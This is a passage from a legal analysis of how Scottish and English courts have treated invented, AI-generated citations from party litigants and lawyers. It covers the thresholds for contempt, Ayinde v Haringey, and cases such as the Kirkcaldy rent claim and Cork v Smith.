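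Sheriff Principal Aisha Anwar, who wrote the opinion, held the pursuer firmly responsible for the waste. She also blamed the courts for letting the pursuer dictate the pace, which delayed other people's cases as well as this one. Neither the pursuer nor the man defending the claim in this appeal had a lawyer, so the court's patience with one party litigant had disadvantaged another.

The judges suggested several orders for litigants who "cannot or will not limit their demand on resources". A court can require them to lodge the authorities they cite, limit the length of their written submissions, allow only one more amendment, or make further steps depend on payment of expenses already owed. These suggestions are obiter because they come in a postscript, after the judges had refused the appeal. However, courts already have an inherent power to manage their own cases, and the suggested orders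 rest on that power.

Neither the suggestions nor the criticism was about AI. Both would still have been appropriate in *Jennings*, because the man had a record of missing time limits and making late changes.

*Curran* also involved a heavier order for expenses. The sheriff had imposed an additional charge of 100%, which doubles what the loser pays for the winner's legal work. His reasons included the amount of work involved and the pursuer's conduct, and the appeal judges left the charge in place. A Scottish court can therefore make a party litigant pay more for creating unnecessary work without finding them in contempt. Ross did not do so in *Jennings*, and nothing in his opinion indicates that NatWest asked him to.

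*Barton* is of limited help on invented cases. It seems fair to expect a litigant to look up a judgment, which is no harder than finding the rule on service by email, but Lord Sumption was talking about rules and orders that a person can find and read. In *Jennings*, Ross did not point to a written rule that required the man to check his cases. If a court made an order of the kind suggested in *Curran*, *Barton* would be a good reason to enforce it.

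### What had changed by July 2026

In *Jennings*, Ross mainly criticised vague writing and mentioned the non-existent cases as an afterthought. In *Bakshi*, going by the passages Scottish Legal News quoted, Ross treated non-existent cases as more serious than the quality of the argument.

His remarks in *Bakshi* on responsibility for borrowed material and on breach of duty to the court were also new. In *Jennings* he had not discussed whether the man knew that the cases were false. His remark there was mainly advice about how to read that man's submissions, whereas the warning in *Bakshi* is addressed to every litigant.

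The judge used the same words in both rulings, saying that the cases "appear to be non-existent". In both appeals he dealt with the substance of the claim and ordered the loser to pay expenses, and no penalty was reported for the citations. Both warnings are obiter.

*Bakshi* received the sterner warning, even though the evidence of AI use was weaker than in *Jennings*, with no reported admission, and fewer cases were missing. This makes sense if the fault lies in putting a false case before a judge, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

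The approach in *Bakshi* may also do more to encourage honesty about using AI. In *Jennings*, Ross gave the disclosed use of ChatGPT as his reason for treating the submissions with caution, and a litigant who reads that might decide not to disclose using AI. Under *Bakshi*, a litigant gains nothing by hiding it, because they are responsible for the false citation either way. Ross may not have intended this. He could have been less patient the second time, and two short passages from one judge are not enough to tell.

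## The Kirkcaldy rent case and the threshold for contempt

Two months after *Jennings* and six months before *Bakshi*, a sheriff in Kirkcaldy considered whether a party litigant had committed contempt of court by citing invented law. Contempt is conduct that defies or obstructs the administration of justice, and courts can punish it with a fine or imprisonment. The litigant, a landlord firm, had cited tribunal decisions that the court could not find, along with rules and a statute that do not exist. It admitted getting them from AI. In *Your Home Partners against Michael William Kellichan and Michelle Hood* [2026] SC KDY 34, the sheriff dismissed the firm's claim and decided, narrowly, not to start contempt proceedings (MacRitchie, 2026).

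### Two rejections and a longer argument

The firm used simple procedure to claim £5,000 in rent arrears from two former tenants. Neither side had a lawyer. The firm had let the property under a private residential tenancy, and section 71 of the Private Housing (Tenancies) (Scotland) Act 2016 gives civil cases "arising from" such a tenancy to the First-tier Tribunal instead of the sheriff.

The firm anticipated the problem and wrote in the claim form that the tribunal had no jurisdiction (legal power to decide the case) because the tenancy had ended. Sheriff MacRitchie told the sheriff clerk, the official who handles the court's paperwork, to reject the claim. The firm emailed back that its "clear understanding" was that a landlord who only wanted money from a finished tenancy should use simple procedure. The sheriff rejected the claim again and had the clerk explain section 71 to the firm.

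The firm replied the same day with a much more detailed argument. It said that once a tenancy had ended, there was no private residential tenancy, and the unpaid rent was a "simple debt". It cited rule 111 of the tribunal's procedure rules, which it said applied only to existing tenancies. It also gave the reference numbers of two decisions in which it said the tribunal had refused to deal with ended tenancies and had sent the landlords to the sheriff court.

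Rule 111 is real, but it only lists what an application must contain. It says nothing about whether the tenancy still exists.

### Looking for the sources

MacRitchie could not find either decision, but he did not assume that someone had made them up. Although tribunal decisions would not have bound him, he thought a landlord might have access to unreported ones and should have the chance to rely on them. He therefore fixed a hearing on the legal point, known as a discussion, and ordered the firm to lodge copies of the decisions.

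His order also covered two pieces of legislation that the firm had mentioned: a section 41A in the "Small Claims (Scotland) Rules" and the opening section of an "Interest on Debts (Scotland) Act 1985". Neither seemed to him to exist. He gave the firm links to two genuine cases that went against its argument and directed it to consider them before the discussion.

The sheriff clerk asked the tribunal for the two decisions, and the tribunal replied that it had no cases with those references. The firm then lodged more submissions, which largely repeated the earlier ones, along with what it presented as extracts from the rules and the Act. The rules, the Act and the quoted wording were all fictitious, although real legislation covers the same subjects. Finally the firm lodged a "Statement in Support of Jurisdiction", which made the same argument without the case references. It offered this "in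 place of the Tribunal cases".

When the partners learned that the decisions did not exist, they said that they too had contacted the tribunal, that it "did not know of" the decisions, and that the firm no longer relied on them. They said they had used online AI in good faith to get the case references, legislation and extracts. MacRitchie therefore had an admission that AI had been used, unlike the judge in *Bakshi*.

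The extracts are the worst part of the case because a typing error could not have produced a section of an Act that does not exist. The firm also lodged them after the sheriff had asked for copies, which gave it an obvious reason to look the Act up.

### One of the decisions was real

Mitchell Skilling later searched for the two decisions and found one of them. In *Jurisdiction of the First-tier Tribunal, AI submissions, and case discoverability* (May 2026), an article for the Law Society of Scotland, he explains that the reference belongs to a November 2019 decision in which the tribunal rejected a landlord's application to recover possession of a property because the landlord's solicitor had not supplied enough information. The decision did not suggest that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, so it did not help the firm. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff rejects AI-derived submissions in rent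 arrears claim by party litigant* also notes that this decision is on the tribunal's website.

The tribunal had therefore given the sheriff clerk a wrong answer about its own records. The firm's argument would still have failed, because the decision did not say what the firm claimed and the legislation was invented. But if MacRitchie had punished the firm for citing two non-existent decisions, he would have been wrong about at least one of them. Skilling could not find the other, which he thinks may be unreported or somewhere in the more than 1,500 pages of listings in the tribunal's database.

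The database lets users filter by type of application or by the parties' names, but not by reference number. Skilling concludes that the firm could not have checked the decisions, and that this is the real problem the case reveals. He is right about the database, but he excuses the firm too readily. It could have asked the tribunal about the decisions before citing them, or left out those it had never read. The poor database also does not explain the reference to the 1985 Act, since anyone can look up legislation for free on the government's website.

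### Why the claim belonged to the tribunal

The best point in the firm's favour came from a genuine document, the Scottish Government's notes on the bill that became the 2016 Act. The notes mention disputes that might arise "during the course of a tenancy", such as a claim for rent arrears. MacRitchie accepted that someone could read this as excluding tenancies that had ended. He rejected that reading because the arrears had built up during the tenancy and because the firm would have had no claim without the tenancy contract.

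One of the cases he had sent to the firm was *Anderson v Stark*, a 2019 decision by Nigel Ross, later the judge in *Bakshi*. Ross held that a dispute over a personal guarantee of tenancy obligations belonged to the tribunal, because the words "arising from" call for a wide approach. A claim for unpaid rent falls within those words much more clearly than a claim on a guarantee does.

The firm had received bad advice from people as well as from AI. The partners said that sheriff officers, who serve documents and enforce court orders, had told them to use the sheriff court, and that the tribunal did not know whether it had jurisdiction. MacRitchie suspected that a tribunal clerk had not wanted to commit to an answer before anyone had applied. He dismissed the claim and agreed to put his reasons in writing so that the firm could show them to the tribunal if necessary.

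### What contempt requires

Scots law treats contempt as an offence of its own kind. It ranges from a spectator's phone ringing in court to a witness refusing to take the oath. Carloway (2022), giving the opinion of five judges in *Petition to the nobile officium by Craig Murray against Her Majesty's Advocate*, adopted an earlier definition under which contempt includes "wilful defiance of, or disrespect towards, the court". (The *nobile officium* is a power to grant a remedy where ordinary procedure offers none.) The hard part is deciding what a person must have intended for their conduct to be wilful.

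If a court has made an order, the prosecution or the other party has to prove little about intention. Murray had published articles likely to identify women who had made allegations against Alex Salmond, the former First Minister, although the trial judge had prohibited this. He said he had tried to stay within the law. Carloway held that there is no strict liability for contempt, so the person must have acted deliberately, but that it is enough to deliberately do something that in fact breaches an order. The judges upheld Murray's sentence of eight months' imprisonment.

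An earlier case is hard to reconcile with that. Two social workers had suspended a mother's contact with her children, contrary to a sheriff's order, because they feared that the children would come to serious harm. *Contempt, or good faith?* (McRae, 2015) explains that the Inner House overturned the finding of contempt against them. It held that their genuine concern was an answer to the allegation even if it was mistaken. Yet the social workers, like Murray, had deliberately done what the order forbade.

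The newer approach now seems to prevail. In June 2026, Poole (2026) followed it in *Petition of the Scottish Information Commissioner against the Scottish Ministers*, after ministers missed the Commissioner's deadline for releasing documents. Legislation allowed Poole to deal with the ministers as if they had committed contempt of court. In her view, contempt can be established without proof of an intention to commit it, though that intention matters when the court chooses a penalty.

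The Kirkcaldy firm had not broken an order when it first cited the tribunal decisions. Poole noted an older suggestion by the Court of Session that, where no order has been broken, a person must have intended to offend the court's dignity or authority to be in contempt. That would help most people who cite invented cases, because they are trying to persuade the judge with what they think is the law.

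Other decisions are stricter. In *Robertson and Another v Her Majesty's Advocate* (2007), a man had insisted on appearing in court naked, which he considered natural and acceptable, according to the High Court of Justiciary's opinion. Lord Gill rejected the argument that the man lacked the necessary intention because he sincerely believed that his conduct was not contemptuous.

The judge in *Bakshi* applied the same principle when giving the Sheriff Appeal Court's opinion in *Secretary of State for Business and Trade against Garry Pettigrew* (Ross, 2025). A man had photographed people in a witness room and helped to spread the pictures online with insulting comments. He said he had not known that they were witnesses in his case. Ross held that this was irrelevant, because the man only had to intend the acts themselves. Whether those acts amounted to contempt was an objective question for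 the court, and nobody had to prove that they had put a witness off.

### Who decides, and the penalties

A judge sitting without a jury decides whether there has been a contempt, and must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The judge in whose court it happened can often deal with it personally. One of the sheriffs who dealt with the naked man considered passing the question of contempt to a colleague, but decided it himself and sentenced the man to three months in prison.

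The Court of Session's *Act of Sederunt (Contempt of Court in Civil Proceedings) 2011* requires a different judge to deal with an alleged contempt if it was aimed at the first judge personally or if it would be inappropriate for that judge to handle it. The first judge writes a statement of the facts and arranges a hearing within three court days of the alleged contempt. The accused person can admit the facts or deny them and give evidence on oath. These proceedings end if the Lord Advocate, who heads Scotland's prosecution service, decides to bring a criminal case instead.

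Section 15 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 sets the maximum penalties for contempt. In a civil case, a sheriff can impose up to three months' imprisonment, a fine of up to £2,500, or both. The Court of Session can impose up to two years' imprisonment and an unlimited fine.

Most contempts deserve much less. Poole only admonished the ministers (a formal reprimand) and ordered them to pay the Commissioner's expenses on a more generous scale than usual. She listed factors that can affect the penalty, including an apology, an explanation, a lack of intent to defy the order, and the help available to the person to avoid the contempt. A party litigant who had trusted a chatbot could rely on several of these.

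### How MacRitchie applied the test

MacRitchie began by noting that false legal references can obstruct justice. These had already wasted the court's time, since he had held the discussion only because the firm claimed to have decisions supporting its position.

He then drew on *Ayinde*, the English ruling on lawyers who cite false cases, under which lawyers who research with AI have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources. He saw no reason to exempt lay people from that duty, because their unchecked citations could seriously obstruct the courts. This is a good reason to want such a duty, but it does not show that Scots law already imposes one, or that breaching it is contempt.

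He was satisfied that the firm had not knowingly tried to mislead the court. But he found "a degree of recklessness", because it had checked the AI's references only after lodging them. He saw "a fine line" between contempt and what the firm had done, and decided that the firm had not crossed it because it had acted in good faith and had "essentially withdrawn" the references before the discussion.

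Someone who intends to mislead knows that the case they cite is false. A reckless person, in the usual legal sense, sees a risk that it is false, or ignores an obvious one, and cites it anyway. A careless person doesn't think about the risk when a reasonable person would have. MacRitchie did not define recklessness, and what he described in the firm's first submissions could just as well be carelessness. Recklessness describes the extracts better, because by then the sheriff's order had given the firm a plain reason to doubt its sources.

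MacRitchie also never said what "the relevant threshold" for contempt was. He cited only *Ayinde* in that part of his note and did not discuss the Scottish cases on wilfulness. In an appeal published by BAILII, a free database of judgments, the High Court quoted Lady Dorrian's warning that the test of wilfulness "is a high one". If MacRitchie had started with that test, he might not have thought the case was so close to contempt.

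Carelessness has appeared in a finding of contempt before. Scottish Legal News' *Mother jailed for contempt of court over failure to allow contact* describes a sheriff who found that a mother's breaches of a contact order were "wilful, inexcusably careless or a flagrant disregard" for the court's authority. The Inner House quashed the finding because the sheriff had heard the contempt case together with the contact dispute, so the outcome of the appeal did not depend on whether inexcusable carelessness was enough for contempt. That case also involved a court order.

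Elder and Campbell, a partner and a trainee at the law firm Aberdein Considine, write in *Sheriff highlights legal dangers of misusing AI* that lay people have a duty to check any legal authority before presenting it. They report MacRitchie's view accurately, but it does not bind other sheriffs. An unrepresented litigant would still be wise to act as if the duty existed.

### What would have changed the result

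If the partners had known that the decisions were false when they cited them, MacRitchie would almost certainly have started contempt proceedings. The order of events therefore matters, but he did not record when the partners contacted the tribunal. If they had done so before citing the decisions, they could hardly have claimed good faith. The later statement left out the case references, which suggests that they stopped relying on the decisions once they had doubts.

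Insisting on the decisions at the discussion would also have hurt the firm, because withdrawing them was half of his reason for sparing it. This helps to explain his closing warning that people in such circumstances could be in contempt "even if done in good faith". The warning is consistent with his reliance on the firm's good faith if honesty protects someone who withdraws a case that nobody can find, but not someone who keeps relying on it.

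MacRitchie could have given more weight to the order to produce copies. The firm never lodged the tribunal decisions, but a court would probably excuse it for failing to produce documents it did not have. The extracts are harder to excuse, because the firm answered a court order with invented legislation. MacRitchie did not consider them separately when he dealt with contempt. He recorded that the firm had abandoned the tribunal decisions, but did not expressly say that it had abandoned the extracts. A stricter sheriff could have found contempt on those facts, though the partners' belief that the text was genuine would still have been an obstacle.

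### Would a careless citation be contempt?

No court has decided whether the kind of citation that Sheriff Principal Ross condemned in July 2026 is contempt, so what follows is analysis. In the passages quoted by Scottish Legal News, Ross wrote of a breach of duty to the court, not of contempt. Knowingly presenting false material would probably be contempt. Carelessness probably would not be enough, although Ross's opinion in *Pettigrew* makes that less certain.

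In *Pettigrew* it was enough that the man intended the act, so whether a litigant who cites an invented case meets that test depends on how a court describes the act. A litigant who lodges a chatbot's argument intends to lodge a document, but does not intend to cite a false case unless they know it is false. If lodging the document were enough, everyone who cited an invented case would have the necessary intention, however hard they had tried to check it. That would come very close to the strict liability that Carloway ruled out.

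If, on the other hand, a litigant has to know that the case is false, recklessness is not enough and the Kirkcaldy firm was never close to contempt. MacRitchie's reasoning depends on a middle position, in which ignoring an obvious risk counts as wilful. That seems sensible, and it would still not put people in contempt for mere carelessness. The firm was at least careless, and he did not find it in contempt.

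Nothing reported about *Bakshi* would support a finding of contempt beyond reasonable doubt. Scottish Legal News mentions no explanation from Bakshi and no withdrawal of the two cases. Without knowing what she believed, or whether she kept relying on the cases after someone questioned them, a court could not tell whether she had been careless, reckless or worse.

The answer may also change once a person knows the risk. Someone who trusted a chatbot before hearing that chatbots invent cases was naive, but a court could fairly call it reckless to do so after a personal warning from a sheriff.

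A judge who wants a firmer basis for contempt can order a litigant to cite only cases they have read, as the judges suggested in *Curran*. A litigant who then cites an unread case has deliberately done what the order forbids, even if they believe the case exists.

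## Ayinde and the stricter treatment of lawyers

The duty to check citations that Sheriff MacRitchie applied to the Kirkcaldy landlord comes from an English judgment about lawyers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, two High Court judges dealt with two unconnected cases together, in both of which lawyers had cited false authorities to a court. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, gave the judgment on 6 June 2025.

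### Five cases about homelessness

Mr Ayinde was challenging the London Borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed a decision that he had no priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, acted for him. A pupil barrister (one still in training) drafted the grounds of his claim and cited five cases that do not exist, including one supposedly from the Court of Appeal. The reference she gave for one of these, *El Gendi v Camden*, belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates.

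She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 required the council to provide accommodation during a review, but section 188(3) says only that the council "may" do so. She later argued that the legal principles in her document were sound and that only the case names were wrong. The judges replied that this missed the point. Her argument was also partly untrue, because she had used *El Gendi* to support her mistake about section 188(3).

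The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and wrote again two weeks later that they did not exist. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. The law centre's solicitor had "I" and "me" changed to "we" but otherwise approved the reply.

The council then applied for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay costs caused by their own misconduct. In the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. According to his judgment, the barrister told him she kept photocopies of cases in a box and had dragged *El Gendi* into her document from a list. He rejected this because she could not have photocopied a case that does not exist, and found that she had cited the cases "not caring whether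 they existed or not".

He made no finding that she had used AI. As the law firm BCLP's *Fake legal authorities* (2025) explains, she had not given evidence on oath or faced cross-examination.

By the time the case reached Sharp, the barrister had deleted her list on the advice of a senior colleague. She had also disclosed that she had put non-existent cases before a county court. She denied using AI tools for research, but said the evening before the hearing that she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were.

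Sharp thought the barrister had either deliberately cited false cases or used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, so there were grounds for contempt proceedings.

A third possibility is that the barrister had told the truth about the search results. Sharp mentioned this but had no evidence for it, and the barrister's own lawyers did not directly argue it. It has seemed less far-fetched since October 2026, when two High Court judges found that a senior prosecutor had relied on a non-existent case in deciding to continue a prosecution. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", but the error did not change the outcome. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious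 case before High Court* (2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service had cited a fictitious authority to the High Court before. A lawyer who copies a case from a search summary has still failed to check it, but has not necessarily lied about using AI.

Sharp decided not to start contempt proceedings. The barrister was very junior, had already received public criticism and faced an investigation by her regulator. Some of the disputed facts were unsuitable for a summary hearing, and proceedings against her alone could not examine whether others had failed to train and supervise her. Sharp added that this decision was "not a precedent". The court referred the barrister to the Bar Standards Board. It also referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) because his response to the council's clear warning had been inadequate. It cleared the paralegal who had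 sent the "cosmetic errors" email on his instructions.

### Forty-five citations from a client

In the other case, Mr Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He had done the legal research himself. He admitted using publicly available AI tools along with legal search engines and other online sources, and said he had trusted the results completely. His solicitor made a witness statement that included the research, which he had not checked.

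A judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or support the point they were cited for. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application.

That last mistake helped the solicitor, because a person trying to deceive a judge would be unlikely to attribute an invented decision to her. Sharp accepted that he had not known the citations were false, so there were no grounds for contempt proceedings. She still described his failure to check them as "lamentable" and referred him and his firm to the SRA, although he had already reported himself. She did not refer the barrister, who had seen the documents and advised against making the application but had not put them before the court.

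### How the court calls lawyers to account

Both cases reached Sharp under the Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 immigration case. It rests on the High Court's inherent power to control its own procedures and enforce the duties lawyers owe to it. A judge worried about a lawyer's conduct can refer the matter to a designated colleague, the Hamid judge, and serious cases go to a court of two or more judges. Ritchie and Dias both made referrals on 9 May 2025, and an order in the High Court case *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (2025) listed a joint hearing for 23 May.

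A Hamid hearing examines the lawyers' conduct, and the clients' dispute may already be over. Haringey had housed Mr Ayinde before Ritchie heard the costs application. The court can also examine the conduct of people other than the one who made the mistake. Sharp warned that at future hearings the court would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to ensure that their lawyers used AI properly.

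The Upper Tribunal (2026) has since issued its own Hamid decision. It said that lawyers who sign a statement about the authorities in their case and then cite false ones should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator. It also warned that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT breaches the client's confidentiality and might justify referral by itself.

### What lawyers must check

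Under *Ayinde*, lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. Sharp gave as examples the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as Mr Al-Haroun's solicitor did.

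Sharp said that free tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". She was describing the tools available in June 2025, but the duty does not depend on how reliable they are. She compared AI research to the work of a trainee, which a lawyer has to answer for however good the trainee is. She also doubted that telling a chatbot not to answer when it is unsure would help much.

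### From public criticism to the police

Sharp then set out what a court can do when lawyers fail in their duties:

| Response | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Rarely enough by itself when a lawyer has put false material before the court |
| Costs orders, including wasted costs | For wasted costs, the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, this caused unnecessary costs, and an order is just |
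| Striking out the case | Depends on the facts |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites false cases |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer may have known that the material was false, or not honestly believed it was true |
| Referral to the police | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, which Sharp expected to be extremely rare |

The choice depends on the facts, including how the false material reached the court, how much time and money it wasted, and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation.

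Contempt can lead to two years in prison. Deliberately using false material to interfere with the administration of justice can also be perverting the course of justice, which has a maximum sentence of life in prison. Sharp knew of one barrister who had been jailed for causing another person to put a fake authority before a court. That case did not involve AI. He was sentenced to 12 months and later lost his right to practise.

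More recently, a former solicitor cited 25 non-existent cases in his appeal against being struck off. He denied using AI and argued that his points were sound anyway. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of the court's process, noting that he had never withdrawn the cases, even after the SRA pointed them out.

### Rodney and claim M00DD215

The County Court at Dudley's judgment in *Mrs Sabrena Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (claim number M00DD215), dated 23 April 2026, concerned the conduct of Mrs Rodney's former solicitors, not her own. His Honour Judge Grimshaw considered contempt, but he did not find anyone in contempt or start contempt proceedings.

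Her case was a small claim about the return of goods. After she lost, the solicitors filed three documents for her appeal. The documents cited one case, with the reference of a family law judgment, for two different propositions, but it supported neither. Another case had the reference of a case against the Home Secretary. Two more had no clear relevance.

The documents also contained phrases that looked like leftover advice from a computer program, such as "Your case contained disputed facts about re-entry" and "your client was a litigant in person". The solicitor in charge of the appeal said that a paralegal had used the firm's case management software, including its legal research assistant, to produce working notes. He accepted that the paralegal might have used AI, that he had not checked the cases, and that the notes should never have gone to the court.

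Grimshaw noted that all the cases seemed to exist, so Lord Pentland was simplifying when he told Glasgow lawyers that the solicitors had submitted "false AI-generated case citations". In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Lee counts a real case with a wrong reference as one of eight common types of hallucination. People also make this mistake without AI, so the stray phrases were better evidence of AI use than the citations were.

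The judge, Grimshaw, accepted that the solicitor was remorseful and had not tried to mislead him. He was less satisfied with the firm's director, whose name appeared at the end of the written argument. She and the solicitor both said the firm's software had put it there. Grimshaw found this explanation hard to accept and held that she bore some responsibility as director.

He referred both solicitors to the SRA and had the judgment published, so that there would be a public record if anything similar happened again. He thought contempt proceedings or a referral to the Hamid judge would be disproportionate, partly because the solicitors had apologised and replaced the written argument once the other side complained.

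His description of their state of mind is confusing. He said there was too little evidence that they knew the material was false, and that negligence is not enough for contempt. Yet he also attributed the errors to a "reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy". If he meant that the solicitors did not care whether the citations were right, it would be hard to say that they honestly believed they were, and under *Ayinde* a lack of honest belief can be contempt. He probably meant serious carelessness, since he accepted the solicitor's explanation as genuine.

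Referral is not automatic. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* reports that His Honour Judge Charman made a wasted costs order against a firm over two fake cases but did not refer the individual solicitor. He considered what had happened "in substance a failure of management" and understood that the costs order would bring the matter to the SRA anyway.

### Cork v Smith and the second letter

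A month after *Rodney*, the High Court dealt with a case in which Pinsent Masons, one of Britain's large law firms, had invented part of a rule. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) began as routine paperwork to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else because he was changing firms. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his work as a liquidator, and Judge Mullen asked what power the court had to order the release.

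The firm replied on 30 March 2026 that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules gave him an express power, and set out the wording. Mullen was surprised, because he knew that part of the rules. He looked up the rule and found that it dealt with who could apply for a transfer. The wording in the letter appeared nowhere in the rules.

In its second letter, the firm claimed that the words were "a summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions and were not meant as a quotation. Mullen did not believe this and ordered the lawyers to explain themselves in witness statements and say whether they had used AI.

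A junior solicitor had put the judge's question to an AI program that the firm was testing, and the program had invented the rule. The firm gave the court 59 pages of the exchanges, which contain repeated warnings from the program to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The last came nine minutes before the solicitor sent the letter. The solicitor removed the quotation marks but kept the italics and the words "provides as follows", so the text still looked like a quotation.

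The junior solicitor then used the same program to help explain the mistake. After the solicitor pasted in the real rule, the program generated advice to admit frankly that the quoted words did not exist. The solicitor asked for changes, and later drafts justified citing the rule with reasons that nobody had considered at the time. A senior associate, who did not know about the AI, assumed that the solicitor had done proper research and suggested describing the text as a summary.

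The associate had approved both letters, and a partner had approved the first. Neither had looked up the rule before the first letter went out. The associate checked it before the second and was confused about why the firm had cited it, but she approved the letter anyway. Mullen accepted that she and the partner had not meant to mislead him, but held that they should have checked the quotation in the first letter and had failed to supervise the junior adequately. He publicly criticised them and the firm. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs, so he only required it to send the SRA his judgment.

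Mullen found the junior's conduct more troubling and considered contempt proceedings. The exchanges could mean that the junior was constructing a cover story, or that the junior had stopped thinking and let the program do it instead. Mullen would have had to hear from the junior to decide which, and he thought the SRA was better placed to investigate. He did not name the junior.

If the second letter had given the true explanation with a proper apology, Mullen might have done no more than make sure the clients did not bear the cost of the first letter. The barrister in *Ayinde* had also made her position worse with her answer to the first complaint. A New York lawyer did the same in *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 case that Sharp summarised. When the court ordered him to produce the cases he had cited, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them and submitted the results.

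### Why lawyers face stricter treatment

Lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. English barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court. Solicitors must not mislead it either, even by leaving something out, and must not waste its time. They must also tell the court about cases and legislation they know of that could affect the outcome. A solicitor remains accountable for work done by others, which is why the solicitor in *Rodney* was accountable for the paralegal's research.

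Lawyers' training is supposed to prepare them for this. The Bar Standards Board expects barristers to be able to draft accurate documents and cite authorities properly from their first day in practice. A litigant in person may not know that judgments have reference numbers, let alone that a real number can belong to a different case from the one cited.

Lawyers' better access to databases is a weaker reason than it seems for treating them more strictly. The barrister in *Ayinde* pointed to a lack of textbooks and subscription services in her chambers, but Sharp gave this little weight because the barrister could have searched the National Archives website or visited a law library. That website is free, so a lay person could have done the same search. A lawyer's real advantage is knowing where to look and understanding the judgment they find.

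The best reason for treating lawyers more strictly is that courts rely on them without checking everything they say. The application in *Cork v Smith* had no opponent who might have noticed the invented rule, and Mullen had expected to deal with it on paper among his other work. Such applications would take far longer if judges had to look up every rule that a solicitor quoted. A judge is less likely to trust a litigant in person's account of the law, so a false citation from one does less damage to that system, although it may take just as long to investigate.

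The regulator makes the largest practical difference because it can investigate more thoroughly than a busy court and can end a lawyer's career. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) considered the case of a lawyer who had used AI to defend himself against disciplinary charges and cited non-existent cases in his answer. He admitted the errors but denied intending to mislead, and the SRA did not allege dishonesty. The tribunal still upheld the allegation about the non-existent cases. He appears to be the registered foreign lawyer whose striking off Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. He was already facing other charges, so the false citations may not have been decisive.

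The difference between lawyers and lay people is much less clear for contempt. The courts considered contempt proceedings in *Ayinde*, *Al-Haroun*, *Rodney* and *Cork v Smith* but did not start them in any of those cases, just as MacRitchie spared the Kirkcaldy firm. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, an English judge "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" spared two litigants in person who had relied on a fake case summary, because a court could not be sure that they had known it was fake. They had no regulator to whom the judge could refer them.

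### What Ayinde means in Scotland

*Ayinde* is an English ruling, so, like *Barton*, it is only persuasive in Scotland. Much of its reasoning applies equally well there, since Scottish judges also have to trust the lawyers who appear before them. But the professional codes and most of the procedural rules in the judgment are English, so a Scottish court would need to find its own basis for a similar order.

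The Law Society of Scotland regulates solicitors, and the Faculty of Advocates regulates advocates (the Scottish equivalent of barristers). Pentland described the Court of Session as the profession's ultimate regulator. The Regulation of Legal Services (Scotland) Act 2025 gives him new powers, as Lord President, to review how well those bodies perform. In his speech to Glasgow lawyers in June 2026, he cited *Ayinde*, *Rodney* and *Cork v Smith* and reminded his audience to follow their regulators' rules on AI. The speech is a good indication of how he would view a Scottish lawyer who cited an invented case, though it does not make law.

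MacRitchie applied the same duty to party litigants, but *Ayinde* offers much less support for doing so. Sharp described a professional duty that arises in professional work. In *Al-Haroun*, a lay person had also put unchecked AI research into his own witness statement. Sharp noted his candour and apology and accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone. She did not say whether he had broken any duty, because the hearing was about the lawyers.

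## Unrepresented parties before two UK tribunals

By Lee's provisional count, 61 of the 100 British incidents in the collection come from the Employment Tribunal, the First-tier Tribunal and the Upper Tribunal, specialist bodies that decide disputes about matters such as tax, employment and immigration. Lee classes 64 of the 100 as cases of litigants in person, including companies without lawyers and lawyers who represent themselves. These figures describe one collection and do not show that lay people make more mistakes than lawyers.

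A document written with AI can create work for its recipients in two ways. Someone may have to search for a case that doesn't exist because the document cites it, even if the citation is only one line, or read an extremely long document, even if every word is true. A tax appeal decided in 2025 shows the first problem, and an employment appeal decided in 2026 shows the second.

### £12,918 of pandemic support

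The tax appeal was about two grants from the Self-Employment Income Support Scheme, which the government set up for people whose businesses had suffered in the coronavirus pandemic. According to the Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), a web developer received £6,890 in May 2020 and £6,028 that September. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, later decided he had not qualified and wanted all £12,918 back.

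The developer had stopped being self-employed in September 2018 and then did the same work through a limited company, of which he was the only director and shareholder. The scheme covered only individuals who carried on a trade themselves. Because a company is legally separate from its owner, HMRC argued that the company had been trading and he had not.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals first, let him keep the first grant. It found that he had honestly believed he was eligible after reading HMRC's guidance and consulting his accountant. HMRC had added a clear statement that limited companies should not claim on 13 May 2020, and the tribunal thought he should have read it before his second claim in September. (He had made his first claim five days after the change, which makes the distinction rather generous.)

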